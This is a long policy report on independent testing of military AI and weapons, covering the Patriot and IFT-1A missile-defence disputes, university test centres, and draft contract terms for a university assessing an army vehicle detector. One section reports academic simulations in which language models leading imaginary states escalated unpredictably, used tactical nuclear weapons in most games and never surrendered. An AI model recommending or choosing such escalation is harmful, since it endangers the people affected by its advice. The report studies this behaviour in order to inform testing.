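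The panel was not completely convinced. It rejected Lewis and Postol's explanation of why the objects were so bright, and one of the six authors had reservations about whether the object was the warhead. The panel reviewed the method but did not remeasure the tapes, so it could not vouch for the individual measurements.

*Response to Science & Global Security Article* objects that Lewis and Postol's definition of success virtually guaranteed that they would find 100 per cent failure. The definition does matter. The Army counted four engagements as successes because the Scud had gone off course or exploded weakly, although Patriot had not destroyed the warhead. But even if all four were among the 28 failures, that would leave 24 failures, against the Army's 18. The reply also argues that the debate had lost its significance because the Army had since upgraded Patriot. That may be true of the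 missile, but it still matters who should assess a weapon after a war.

It is hard to tell how much the MIT work changed. The Army had already cut its figure to 69 per cent before anyone analysed the footage. It announced the drop to 59 per cent at a hearing in April 1992 that also included Postol's findings and criticism from congressional analysts. In 1994, the American Physical Society offered to compare the footage with the classified scores. The Pentagon declined, saying that another independent review would add little. Sullivan and colleagues conclude that the programme office and the manufacturer should not have been the only ones allowed to study the weapon's performance.

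### The missile-defence test of 1997

In June 1997, the Pentagon launched a Boeing sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and nine decoys. Boeing's subcontractor, TRW, had written software to pick out the warhead. The flight, called Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), was an early experiment, and the sensor was not meant to hit anything. TRW ran its software on the flight data afterwards and reported that the software had identified the mock warhead.

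Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in 1996, was already suing the company for allegedly misleading the government about a planned addition to the software. She later added the company's account of IFT-1A to her claims. Nichols Research, a contractor that helped the Pentagon oversee the work, found that the software met its requirements in 45 of 48 simulated cases. But Nichols gave the software perfect information about how the warhead and decoys would look, and did not use data from the flight. A Pentagon criminal investigator doubted that Nichols could be objective, so the missile-defence programme office ordered another review.

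#### The review involving Lincoln Laboratory

GAO's *Missile Defense* (2002) reports that the office used an existing advisory group, whose director selected five scientists from three federally funded research centres: two from Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Air Force, two from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one from the Aerospace Corporation. Programme officials relied on the rules for such centres to make the review independent, but the office whose test was in dispute set the task and allowed two months for it.

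The team reported that the software was well designed and worked properly, and that their own calculations gave essentially the same results as TRW's. They also called the software fragile, because its performance could fall sharply if the targets did not look as expected.

However, the team received only about a third of the signals the sensor had collected, and Boeing and then TRW had already processed them. Its information on what the targets should look like also came from TRW, from 200 of the company's 1,000 simulations. GAO concluded that the team had not definitively proved or disproved TRW's claim. A member of the team replied that using the companies' data was appropriate because Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data.

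An assessor of the vehicle detector could make the same mistake. If the supplier selects and cleans the test images, the assessor can confirm that the supplier counted the hits correctly, but not that the detector works on the images the supplier left out.

In March 1999, soon after the review, the Justice Department decided not to join Schwartz's lawsuit, relying mainly on the reports by Nichols and the team.

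#### Postol's allegations and the official answers

In May 2000, Postol wrote to the White House, alleging that the contractors and the programme office had misrepresented the test. In an attached paper, *Misinterpretation of the IFT-1A Experiment Due to Tampering With the Data*, he argued that the warhead's motion should have made its signal rise and fall in a distinctive way, but that none of the signals did. He also alleged that the review team had stopped and restarted its analysis at a point where the warhead happened to be bright. He had seen a redacted draft of the team's report, but not the full classified record.

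The FBI found no criminal fraud and called the matter a scientific dispute. *Investigation of Alleged Research Misconduct by Lincoln Laboratory Members* (Godfrey, 2007) is the most detailed official answer. The two sides gave the following accounts of the main technical points.

| Question | Critics' account | Godfrey's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Did the team leave out data that mattered? | It analysed 17 seconds. Up to 11 more were usable, and would have led the software to choose a decoy. | About seven more were useful. The software still chose the warhead, though one decoy's probability rose significantly near the end. |
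| Did the signal rise and fall regularly? | No, so the team's analysis of this feature was wrong. | Yes, although the graphs that Postol apparently had did not show it clearly. |
| Did the sensor's faults matter? | It was too warm and its calibration was uncertain. | It produced adequate data, but the team should have discussed the faults in its report. |

Godfrey cleared the Lincoln scientists of misconduct, which federal policy defines as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. That finding does not establish that the software worked. He also wrote that the team should have made its caveats more prominent, and that the data did not fully support the contractors' and the Pentagon's claims about the test.

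Press reports sometimes went further than the auditors. Fox News reported in *GAO: 1997 Missile Defense Test Was Flawed* that the auditors found an MIT review team had exaggerated the test's success. According to Godfrey, the auditors' two reports summarised the team's work and pointed out its limits, but gave no opinion on whether it was adequate.

#### How secrecy stopped MIT's own inquiry

Postol also asked MIT to investigate the team's report, which he called fraudulent, although he said he had not accused its Lincoln authors of misconduct. In 2002, MIT asked one of its professors, Edward Crawley, to decide whether a full investigation was justified. In his first draft, Crawley concluded that it was not. After Postol objected, Crawley recommended an investigation and listed six unresolved issues, including the missing data and the sensor's faults.

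MIT told the Missile Defense Agency in February 2003 that it intended to investigate Postol's allegations. The agency cited national security and refused to give MIT the classified documents it needed. The agency also said that the allegations appeared to misuse the academic process to revive challenges that others had found baseless. MIT had a contract to run the laboratory and a duty to investigate its researchers, but could not carry out that duty without the agency's permission.

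In late 2005, MIT and the Pentagon agreed that the Pentagon would investigate instead. It appointed Brendan Godfrey, who directed the Air Force's basic research office, with Norman Augustine, a retired industry executive, as his adviser. They interviewed nearly 50 people and reviewed more than 160 documents, many of them classified. Their report appeared in January 2007, about eight years after the team's own. By then memories had faded and one key participant had died.

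This investigation had the access that MIT lacked, but it was not very independent. Godfrey worked for the Air Force, which sponsors Lincoln Laboratory. Augustine had served on MIT's board and worked on missile defence. He disclosed this, and Pentagon lawyers accepted it. An MIT investigation would have had a different conflict of interest, because the university would have been judging its own laboratory.

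The dispute had little effect on the weapon. By the time Postol wrote to the White House, the programme had already chosen Raytheon's interceptor over the one that would have used TRW's software.

#### A narrower question for Utah State University

The auditors doubted whether such a warm sensor could have collected any usable signals, so they hired experts at Utah State University's Space Dynamics Laboratory. The experts found that the higher temperature had cut the sensor's detection range by about 7 per cent. They blamed most of the false detections on electrical noise from the power supply. They traced the poor cooling to an obstruction in the gas flow and considered the sensor's design sound.

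This is probably the most useful university testing in the dispute. The auditors asked a narrow question, did not report to the programme, and published the main findings. The university's experts were not fully independent, because their laboratory also did missile-defence work for the Pentagon. They also assessed only the sensor, not the software, so they could not settle whether TRW's claim was true.

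### What universities do under contract

Universities also do a lot of defence testing that gets little publicity. In the United States, much of it takes place at university-affiliated research centres, which are laboratories that universities run under long-term defence contracts. The Pentagon has about 15 of them, and they employ staff with security clearances. It can give them work without competition to keep particular skills available. Like federally funded research centres, they must avoid conflicts of interest, but they generally have more freedom to compete for other work than those centres do.

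#### Johns Hopkins University

The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, the largest of these centres, has helped the US Navy evaluate submarine-launched ballistic missiles since Polaris, around 1960. Its analysts estimate the missiles' accuracy and reliability from test flights, including flights of missiles taken from operational submarines. This work shows that a university with security-cleared staff and steady funding can assess a fielded weapon over a long period. But most of the results are secret, so outsiders cannot check how good the assessments are.

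The laboratory has also acted as a referee for AI developers. In 2020, it ran DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated fighter aircraft. The laboratory built the simulated arena and some of the opponents. The winning program, by the company Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

This arrangement let competitors face the same test without having to trust each other. However, the programs received perfect information about the opponent's position, which a real aircraft would have to work out from its sensors. The test therefore compared research software and did not assess a usable weapon.

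#### Virginia Tech and the Acquisition Innovation Research Center

*Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (Freeman, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) describes a year of work for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center, which brings together researchers from several universities, held the contract. Virginia Tech led the team, which also had members from Georgia Tech, Penn State, George Washington University, Florida International University and the University of Arizona.

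The team mostly supplied methods. For example, it developed statistical techniques for combining results from contractors' tests, simulations, developmental tests and operational tests. It studied how to test a model when testers know little about its algorithms, and wrote early software to automate searches for security weaknesses. For its work on digital test planning, it reviewed 67 publications and interviewed 11 experts, then built a model of how the parts of a test plan fit together. It tried the model on a real radar test plan with sensitive details removed.

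The team also reviewed policy for the test office and advised it on staffing. The researchers planned case studies on actual defence programmes for the following year, so their first year of work did not assess any fielded AI system. The contract gave them regular contact with the officials who use such methods, which outside academics rarely get.

The Pentagon's independent test office sponsored these researchers, which put them in a better position than the IFT-1A team because their sponsor was not a programme with a stake in passing a test. But they depended on the office for money and direction, and would have had a conflict of interest if asked to judge whether its methods were good enough. The contracts are also vulnerable to cuts like those Hegseth ordered at the office in 2025.

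#### Carnegie Mellon University

In 2023, the Pentagon's research office and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation. Trust is calibrated when operators trust a system about as much as its performance justifies. The centre develops ways to measure this and has published guidance for people who develop and test autonomous weapons.

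This work supplies methods that could help the army plan its trial of whether analysts reject false marks, but the army would still have to run the trial. The centre does not appear to have published test results for a named system in service.

### Universities among NATO DIANA's test centres

DIANA is NATO's programme for helping start-ups turn commercial technology into defence products. In 2024, it announced a network of 182 test centres in 28 allied countries. The network includes university laboratories as well as military ranges, government institutes and companies.

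These centres mainly serve the start-ups. DIANA gives a company a grant, and the company can spend part of it on testing at a centre. A start-up with an early version of the vehicle detector might use a university's drone laboratory to see how well the detector works in fog. This is a developmental test, and the company is the customer, so it can choose a test that makes its product look good. A buyer may see only the results the company wants to share.

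Membership of DIANA's network shows that a university has useful facilities, but not that it has acted as an independent assessor. DIANA does not appear to have published any university centre's assessment of an AI system in military service. A buyer could still use such a centre, but should write the test plan itself and receive the results directly.

### Academic tests of language models in simulated crises

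Commercial language models are unusually accessible to university researchers, because anyone with an account can test them. Since 2024, researchers have placed these models in simulated international crises and recorded their decisions.

#### Simulations from 2024 and 2025

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, from Georgia Tech, Stanford and other institutions, had copies of the same model lead eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could choose among 27 kinds of action, from sending a message to launching a nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models in three scenarios, one of which began without a crisis. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and a few runs included nuclear attacks. The most violent model was a version of GPT-4 that had not received the usual safety training.

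The study had no human players, so it could not show whether people would have escalated less. To address this, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled those of the human teams but differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made little difference to its decisions, so the models were a poor substitute for teams of real people with strong views.

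Aryan Shrivastava and colleagues let models write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. When asked the same question again, a model often gave an answer with a different meaning. Rewording a question without changing its meaning could change the answers even more. An officer who asks a planning assistant only once may therefore mistake one of several possible answers for the only one it would give.

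In 2025, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and its partners tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Some models recommended escalation significantly more often than others.

#### Nuclear crises with 2026 models

In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a study in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, played 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match.

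At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. Full-scale nuclear war was much rarer. No model ever gave way or surrendered. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when an announced deadline was close.

If the games were independent, 20 out of 21 would be consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from about 76 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. The uncertainty is larger because the same three models played every game under similar rules. The percentage also depends on the game's design. Players are more likely to use nuclear weapons in a game about nuclear rivals that offers many nuclear options, and a model may respond as if the game were fiction.

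#### What the results can say about military systems

These studies are weak evidence about how often a military system would recommend escalation. A model in a system such as the Pentagon's Agent Network would have different instructions, classified data, software limits and a human commander. In most of the simulations, the models made the decisions themselves. Many of the models tested are also out of date.

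The studies are better evidence about what testers should look for. They give a tester reasons to repeat each question, reword it, add a deadline, and compare the answers with those of experienced officers. A ministry could run the same scenarios on the product it plans to buy and measure how often officers accept an escalatory recommendation. University researchers could design that test but would need access to the product to run it. No ministry appears to have said publicly that it changed a system because of these studies.

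### Comparing access, independence and effect

| Work | Access | Independence | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis and Postol on Patriot | Public footage | Not commissioned by the Army or Raytheon | Added to pressure on the Army's figures |
| Review team on IFT-1A | Classified data that contractors had processed | Commissioned by the missile-defence programme | Helped persuade the Justice Department not to join a lawsuit |
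| Postol on IFT-1A | Redacted draft and other documents | No role in the programme | Years of investigations, no finding of misconduct |
| Utah State on IFT-1A's sensor | Sensor information, through the auditors | Hired by the auditors, but did other missile-defence work | Answered one technical question |
| Johns Hopkins on submarine missiles | Flight-test data | Long-term Navy contract | Regular estimates for the Navy, mostly secret |
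| Freeman and colleagues on test methods | Test officials and documents | Paid by the Pentagon's test office | Methods and policy advice |
| Academics on language models | Commercial models, but no military products | Chose their own questions | Ideas for tests, no known change to a military system |

In these cases, the researchers who were freest to criticise usually saw the least data. Postol had only part of the record on IFT-1A, and Godfrey rejected his claim about the signals partly because of data that Postol apparently lacked. The review team had better access, but it accepted data from the companies whose claims it was checking. Besides asking whether a university had access, a buyer therefore also needs to know who selected the data and whether the researchers could ask for more.

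Lack of access mattered less in the Patriot case because the Army's claim was so large. The Army said that most engagements had succeeded, but the footage showed Patriots missing by many times the distance at which they could destroy a Scud. The same footage could not have settled whether a claimed success rate of 10 per cent was true. Public evidence can therefore expose a greatly exaggerated claim about the vehicle detector, such as 95 per cent recall when the true figure is 30. Distinguishing 95 per cent recall from 92 would require sealed test data and enough trials.

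The Utah State auditors could obtain information and had no programme to defend, which shows that testers can have some access and some independence at the same time. But they asked about only one component, after the flight, when there was no delivery date to meet. The public record contains no case in which a university had full access to a military AI system, tested it before fielding, and published a verdict the programme could not block.

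## Terms on which a university could act as a neutral assessor

No past case offers a ready template, so the army would have to write its own terms for a university to test the vehicle detector, but it has a reason to try. Goussac and Boulanin (2026) argue in *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* that governments' legal obligations and policy commitments require them to keep an independent capacity to test suppliers' claims. Karner and colleagues found no authoritative independent organisation in Britain with the legitimacy to inspect and approve AI for defence and security.

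### What a university would bring

In oral evidence to the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee (*Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK Defence*, 2024), James Black of the research organisation RAND Europe listed university research and computer vision among Britain's strengths in AI. The vehicle detector is a computer-vision system, so a good university group should know how such models fail.

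Universities also outlast most AI start-ups. Simona Soare of Lancaster University told the same session that only about one in five or six AI start-ups survives beyond four years. If the army keeps the detector for ten years, a start-up that ran the first test may close before the third.

A university normally has no detector to sell, but its staff may, because professors of computer vision often start or advise companies. The army therefore has to check the interests of each team member as well as those of the university.

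Academics usually publish their methods, which lets rivals find their mistakes, and a university that approved a bad detector would risk its reputation. But if the report stays secret, outsiders can't catch a mistake and the university may lose nothing by making one. The research group also gets most of the benefit of the contract, while damage to the university's reputation would affect thousands of people who had no part in the test.

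### Money from ministries and arms firms

Many universities with the right skills already take defence money. The University of Manchester received £829,000 from BAE Systems in 2025, according to The Manchester Tab's *Students campaign against the University of Manchester joining defence alliance* (2026). That is less than 0.1 per cent of the university's income, which exceeds £1 billion a year. But £829,000 could pay for a team of perhaps eight or ten researchers. If those researchers tested a BAE product, their group might depend on the company even though the university did not. The army should therefore ask what share of the group's income comes from the supplier.

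The best evidence on whether funding affects findings comes from other fields. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and colleagues pooled studies of drugs and medical devices and found that those sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than the rest. The usual measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Manufacturers may sponsor studies of products they expect to work, so the comparison can't prove that sponsorship changed the results.

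An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides more convincing evidence. Industrial plants there chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed the rules for a random group of plants. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The changes were made together, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from the central fund, and measuring smoke is simpler than testing a detector. Still, the experiment suggests that an army should not rely on its assessor's honesty alone.

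For the vehicle detector, the equivalent would be a test fund that the programme office doesn't control and that pays the same fee whether the detector passes or fails. The ministry would have to employ somebody outside the programme who understands test plans well enough to spend the money sensibly. The university would still depend on the ministry for other work.

That dependence may grow in Britain. Times Higher Education's *Universities join new UK ‘defence alliance’ to boost research* (2026) reported that the Defence Universities Alliance, a partnership between universities and the Ministry of Defence, launched on 13 July 2026 with 35 institutions. One of its purposes is to "bring universities into the defence industrial base", according to the ministry's *Defence Universities Alliance Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Membership brings no funding at present, but the ministry may later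 create funding that is reserved for members or favours them. It will also monitor members and can expel any that act against the alliance's aims.

Nothing in those rules treats a critical test report as such behaviour, and a university can leave without penalty. The Ministry of Defence's *Defence Universities Alliance Charter* (2026) also commits members to a national agreement on research integrity. So membership is no reason to reject an assessor, but the contract should state that an unfavourable report can't affect membership or later grants. Paying the assessor through UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, would not make it fully independent of defence interests either, because one aim of the charter is to get more support for defence from UKRI funding.

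Excluding everyone who has taken defence money would remove most people with relevant experience. Disclosure is a safeguard that would keep them eligible. For example, Goussac and Boulanin name the Canadian and Dutch defence ministries as funders of their study. Readers know about the interest but still have to guess whether it affected the work.

### Security clearance and foreign students

Edward Stringer, a retired air marshal, told the House of Commons Defence Sub-Committee that companies trying to work with universities struggle to find many British students and instead meet many Chinese ones. He was repeating what friends in industry had told him, so this is weak evidence about numbers. But a university group may well have only a few members who could get clearance to see the detector's test images.

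The university can divide the work so that fewer people need clearance. Uncleared researchers write the test plan and the scoring software, and try the software on synthetic images. Cleared colleagues then run it on the real ones. The 153 flights for the claim about buses would produce 7,650 frames at 50 per flight, which one cleared person could check in about 64 hours at 30 seconds per frame. Finding out why the detector failed on a particular bus is harder, because the group's best specialist may not be allowed to see the image.

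The cleared staff also need a secure room and network, often called an enclave. In the United States, an enclave for sensitive but unclassified data must meet the NIST SP 800-171 security standard, and classified images need stricter arrangements. The Department of War (2026) said in a contracting memo that its chief information officer had suspended the next phase of cyber certification, due that November. Officials may ask contractors to assess themselves in the meantime, but contractors must still meet the standard. A university may therefore save the cost of an outside inspection, but it still has to pay for the security controls.

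Enclaves can also weaken independence. Suppose one costs £500,000 a year to run and each test contributes £100,000. The university needs five defence tests a year to break even, and it may become reluctant to annoy its customers. A shared government enclave would reduce that pressure, but the government would control the room and the computers, so the university would need the right to install its own scoring software and keep a log of every run.

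### Export controls

American universities can often share research freely because of the fundamental research exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which regulates exports of civilian technology with military uses, sets out one version in *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. This version covers research whose results scientists ordinarily publish, if the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

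An assessment of the vehicle detector would rarely qualify for the fundamental research exclusion. The exclusion covers what researchers discover, but not controlled software that a supplier gives them. The University of Akron's *Fundamental Research* adds that it doesn't cover testing that nobody intends to publish. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, tells its staff that they also lose the exclusion if they accept limits on team members' citizenship.

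Under the BIS rules, research can keep the exclusion despite some review before publication, such as a sponsor's check that a paper doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's commercial secrets. Government-funded work under security controls can also qualify once the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish. But a detector built for an army would probably come under separate rules on arms exports. Those rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), no longer treat university work as fundamental research if the university accepts other restrictions on publishing it. CustomsMobile, which reproduces US regulations, carried the same wording in February 2026.

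American export rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign student as an export to that student's country, even if the student never leaves campus. The university may therefore need a licence before the student can join the team.

Britain has no such rule about transfers entirely within the country, according to the UK government's *Export controls applying to academic research*. Some foreign students need a separate certificate to study sensitive subjects, and they may still lack clearance. But British export law is stricter about military research in that its exemption for basic science covers only technology with both civilian and military uses, not technology on the military list. Even sending a controlled draft to a reviewer abroad requires a licence, because the work isn't public until it's published. A breach can carry up to ten years in prison.

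Lawyers can reduce these problems by splitting the commission into two contracts. One would pay for new test methods, using public or invented data, and the university could publish them. The other would cover the detector under full controls. Some ideas would not transfer easily between the two, because a researcher who had seen the detector fail under nets could hardly publish a new net test without hinting at that failure.

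### Results that nobody can publish

A report that the detector misses 40 per cent of vehicles under nets at dusk would be useful to both the risk owner and the enemy. The ministry therefore has a good reason to keep such results secret, but it may also do so merely to avoid embarrassment.

*Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause in American defence contracts, bars a contractor from releasing even unclassified information about the contract or a related programme without an official's written approval. The main exceptions are information already in the public domain and work that the contracting officer has declared in writing to be fundamental research. The contractor must ask at least ten business days before the planned release. The clause sets no deadline for the official's answer, so a long delay can have the same effect as a refusal.

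A common compromise is to publish the methods but not the results. Other specialists could then check that the sample was large enough and the scoring was sensible, but they would not know whether the detector passed. A programme could announce that a respected university had tested its detector, without mentioning that the university had found it unfit for use.

The contract can close that loophole by allowing the ministry to advertise the test only if the university may say whether the evidence supported each claim. An enemy would learn something from "The evidence did not support the claim about concealed vehicles", but much less than from a table of failure rates. If a report must remain secret, the university could publish the file's digital fingerprint on the day it delivers the report, so that an auditor can later check the ministry's copy against it.

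These terms protect the record but do little for an academic's career. A doctoral student who spends three years on results that nobody can read may have no thesis. Permanent research staff should do the secret work, and they will cost more than students.

### Ranges, operators and staff who leave

Few universities have a range where they can hide tanks, or trained military analysts who could use the detector, so the army has to provide both. Students would be a poor substitute for the analysts, since West Point cadets and members of the public responded differently to advice from AI.

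If the army provides the range, it could also make the test easier. Its crew might park most of the tanks in the open because camouflage nets take an hour to put up. The university can prevent this by listing the test conditions in advance and choosing each day's conditions by lot that morning. The crew will sometimes lose a day waiting for rain or dusk, so the army has to book more range time than the flights alone require.

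The same flights produce the sealed test data, which the university should hold in the enclave. Some images may leak despite good security. A second, smaller batch of flights, made after the supplier hands over the detector, can help reveal a leak. Suppose the detector finds 177 of 181 vehicles in the sealed data but only 53 of 60 in the new batch. If both batches were equally difficult, a gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100. The university would then have to find out whether the images had leaked or the new conditions were harder.

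Staff turnover is another weakness. Many researchers work on contracts of two or three years. If each of five people has an 80 per cent chance of staying for another year, the chance that the whole team stays is about one in three for one year and one in nine for two. A five-year contract with the army would let the university hire permanent staff and train two people for each important task. But the army would then pay some staff during quiet months and find it harder to replace a team that performs badly.

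### Liability and accreditation

If the university reports that the detector rarely marks buses, and months later a strike kills the passengers on one, their families might sue the university. The supplier might also sue if it loses a sale because of a bad report. It is uncertain whether a court would hold a tester liable for an attack that an officer ordered. A disclaimer would not be enough protection, because English law does not let an organisation use a contract term to escape liability for death or injury caused by its negligence.

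The ministry could agree to pay the university's legal costs and any damages. Goussac and Boulanin point out that the contract should settle who is responsible for particular risks and failures. The ministry's promise should cover honest mistakes but not fraud or recklessness, because covering those would give the university less reason to be careful. The payments could not compensate the university for a ruined reputation. The university should state whether the evidence supports each claim about the detector, for which version and in which conditions. It should avoid declaring the detector "safe" and leave the decision to the risk owner.

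Laboratories can also reassure customers through accreditation. ISO/IEC 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, requires a laboratory to show competence and impartiality in the specific tests for which it seeks accreditation, so a certificate for measuring camera blur would be little evidence of a group's ability to find hidden tanks. A university AI group may never have applied for accreditation, and Karner and colleagues warn that accreditation bodies may themselves lack the specialist knowledge to judge AI assurance.

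The army could instead set the university a practical examination before the real test. It could hand over an old detector with ten planted faults, such as a tendency to ignore lorries with white roofs, and require the university to find at least eight. The examination would take several weeks, and somebody would have to plant the faults. A university that passed might still miss a kind of fault that the examiners hadn't thought of.

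### Opposition on campus

Students at Manchester occupied the entrances of the building where the minister launched the alliance, and one climbed onto the roof. Mansfield's *Staff push back against Welsh universities joining UK defence alliance* reports that union branches at Cardiff and Swansea passed motions against joining. They feared that the alliance would influence research priorities and compromise the universities' independence. Cardiff University replied that these concerns did not represent all staff, and that many of its academics wanted to contribute to national security.

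These protests mainly concern defence research, careers and links with arms companies. Some protesters might welcome a critical test of a military system, while others would say that any test helps the army use it. Either way, if a university signs a contract in secret and then loses half its team in a dispute, it will not finish the work on time.

RUSI's *Can the Defence Universities Alliance Deliver Without Compromise?*, a commentary by doctoral researcher Meghan Udale, calls for clear governance and transparent ethical review. Before signing a contract to test the detector, the university could publish the work's purpose, sponsor and fee and its own rights to publish, and invite staff and students to respond. This might delay the work by a few months, and some people would still object on principle.

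Durham University says its staff may decline to take part in defence work and may criticise it publicly. A university acting as an assessor should offer the same freedom. However, if everyone with doubts about military AI declines, the remaining team may be too sympathetic to the programme. The university could ask a sceptical colleague with security clearance to review the test plan and the draft report.

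### Two test groups and a route for dissent

The army could also hire two groups that don't share their results until both have finished. The overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults remain. Suppose one group finds 12 faults and the other finds 10, including six that both found. The second group found half of the first group's faults, so it may have found about half of all the faults. That suggests there are about 20 faults in total. The two groups have found 16 of them, so perhaps four remain.

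The true number of faults is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the easy ones. If the groups trained at the same laboratory and use the same software, they may also miss the same difficult ones. Two complete tests would nearly double the university costs. It would be cheaper for the second group to repeat a fifth of the scoring and spend a few weeks looking for faults in its own way.

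A second group doesn't help if the programme ignores both reports. In the dispute over MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, critics had no agreed way to get secret evidence examined. The contract should therefore name a body outside the ministry, such as Britain's National Audit Office or the US Government Accountability Office, where any team member with security clearance can send concerns. That body could then report to legislators, with a secret annex if the rules allow it.

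Auditors need cleared technical staff for this, and some complaints will be wrong or trivial. Auditors can report a problem but have no power to keep the detector out of service. But a programme manager who knows an auditor can read the full report has less reason to suppress it.

### A commission for the vehicle detector

If the risk owner commissioned the test, the university would do the parts that need research skill, and the army would keep the parts that need command authority.

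| Task | University's part | Army's part |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan, sample sizes and statistics | Does the work alone | Approves the claims, but not the analysis |
| Study of explanations | Runs it and analyses the results | Lends serving analysts as participants |
| Attack tests | Designs patterns and disguises | Supplies vehicles, and a red team with knowledge of the enemy |
| Simulator checks | Chooses conditions and compares predictions with results | Flies the drone |
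| Operational trial | Observes and may comment | A military test organisation runs it |
| Accepting the remaining risk | None | The risk owner decides |

For the army's main claim, the university chooses the plan that tests 181 vehicles and allows at most four misses. It counts each flight as one trial, so it needs 181 flights at varied sites. Those flights also cover the 153 needed for the claim about buses, provided enough different buses appear.

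The earlier plan for vehicles under nets required 14 successes out of 14. A detector that really finds 95 per cent of them would fail that test about half the time. If the test used 30 vehicles and allowed two misses, the same detector would pass about 81 per cent of the time, and a pass would still give the army 95 per cent confidence that recall is at least 80 per cent. The university therefore asks for at least 30 flights with nets.

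The work might take a year:

1. In the first three months, the university writes its plan, then reads the supplier's fault log and adds any missing tests. It also takes the examination with planted faults.
2. The supplier hands over a finished detector, and the university records its fingerprint.
3. Over the next five months, the army flies the agreed conditions, and cleared staff score the results. The attack tests and the explanation study take place in the same period.
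4. The university spends two months checking the results, while a second group repeats a fifth of the scoring.
5. In the last two months, the university delivers its report and answers questions. The risk owner then decides whether the detector is ready for an operational trial.

At six flights a day, 181 flights take 31 days. If the range costs £10,000 a day, the flights cost £310,000. Five university staff at £100,000 each add £500,000, and the enclave and the second group might add £100,000 each, for a total of about £1 million. These prices are invented, but on these figures the assessment could cost a third as much as a £3 million detector, so the army couldn't afford it for every small system. It makes most sense where an error could kill people, or where several programmes can reuse the test plan and images.

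### The main contract terms

The following terms would go into the contract, and the supplier's own contract with the army would need matching duties.

| Subject | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Payment | The risk owner's headquarters pays from a fund outside the programme office. The fee doesn't depend on the result, and cancelling the test doesn't cancel the fee. |
| Interests | Nobody on the team has worked for, advised or owned shares in the supplier or a competitor in the past three years. The group declares all its defence income. |
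| Access | The supplier provides the detector, training records and fault log within 30 days. If anything is missing, the report says so and lists the claims affected. |
| Choice of data | The university chooses the test conditions. Anyone who removes an image or flight from the results must give a written reason. |
| Repairs | The university reports faults but doesn't fix them or sell the supplier advice on fixing them. |
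| Report | The risk owner, programme office and supplier receive it on the same day. They have 20 working days to point out errors. The university decides what to change and attaches their comments. |
| Publication | A security reviewer outside the programme answers each request within 30 days, with written reasons for any deletion. |
| Dissent | Any team member may add a dissenting note to the report or take a concern to the named auditor. |
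| Liability | The ministry covers claims that arise from honest work, including claims by the supplier. |
| Validity | The findings apply only to the tested version and conditions, and the army may not quote them for any other. |

A supplier may refuse these terms, particularly access to training records. The army has the most leverage before it buys the detector, so it should include the terms in the invitation to bid. Once the detector is in service and analysts depend on it, the supplier can refuse at little risk.

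### Signs that neutrality is failing

Even a well-drafted contract won't stop people from becoming friendly, tired or dependent on the next fee. The risk owner should look out for the following signs:

- The programme office cuts the number of flights, but the claims in the report stay the same.
- The supplier chooses or cleans the images before the university sees them.
- The university asks for missing data once, gets no answer and drops the request.
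- The group starts to negotiate a research grant or a consultancy with the supplier during the test.
- Team members help to repair the detector and then assess the repaired version.
- The ministry releases favourable findings quickly and holds unfavourable ones for review.
- A dissenting note appears in the draft but not in the final report, and its author can't explain why.

Suppose the university makes ten changes to its draft report after hearing from the supplier, and all ten make the detector look better. If corrections were equally likely to go either way, that would happen about once in 1,000 reports. But suppliers naturally point out the errors that hurt them, so the pattern doesn't prove that anybody gave in to pressure. The risk owner should still have the second group check the ten changes against the raw results before relying on the report.
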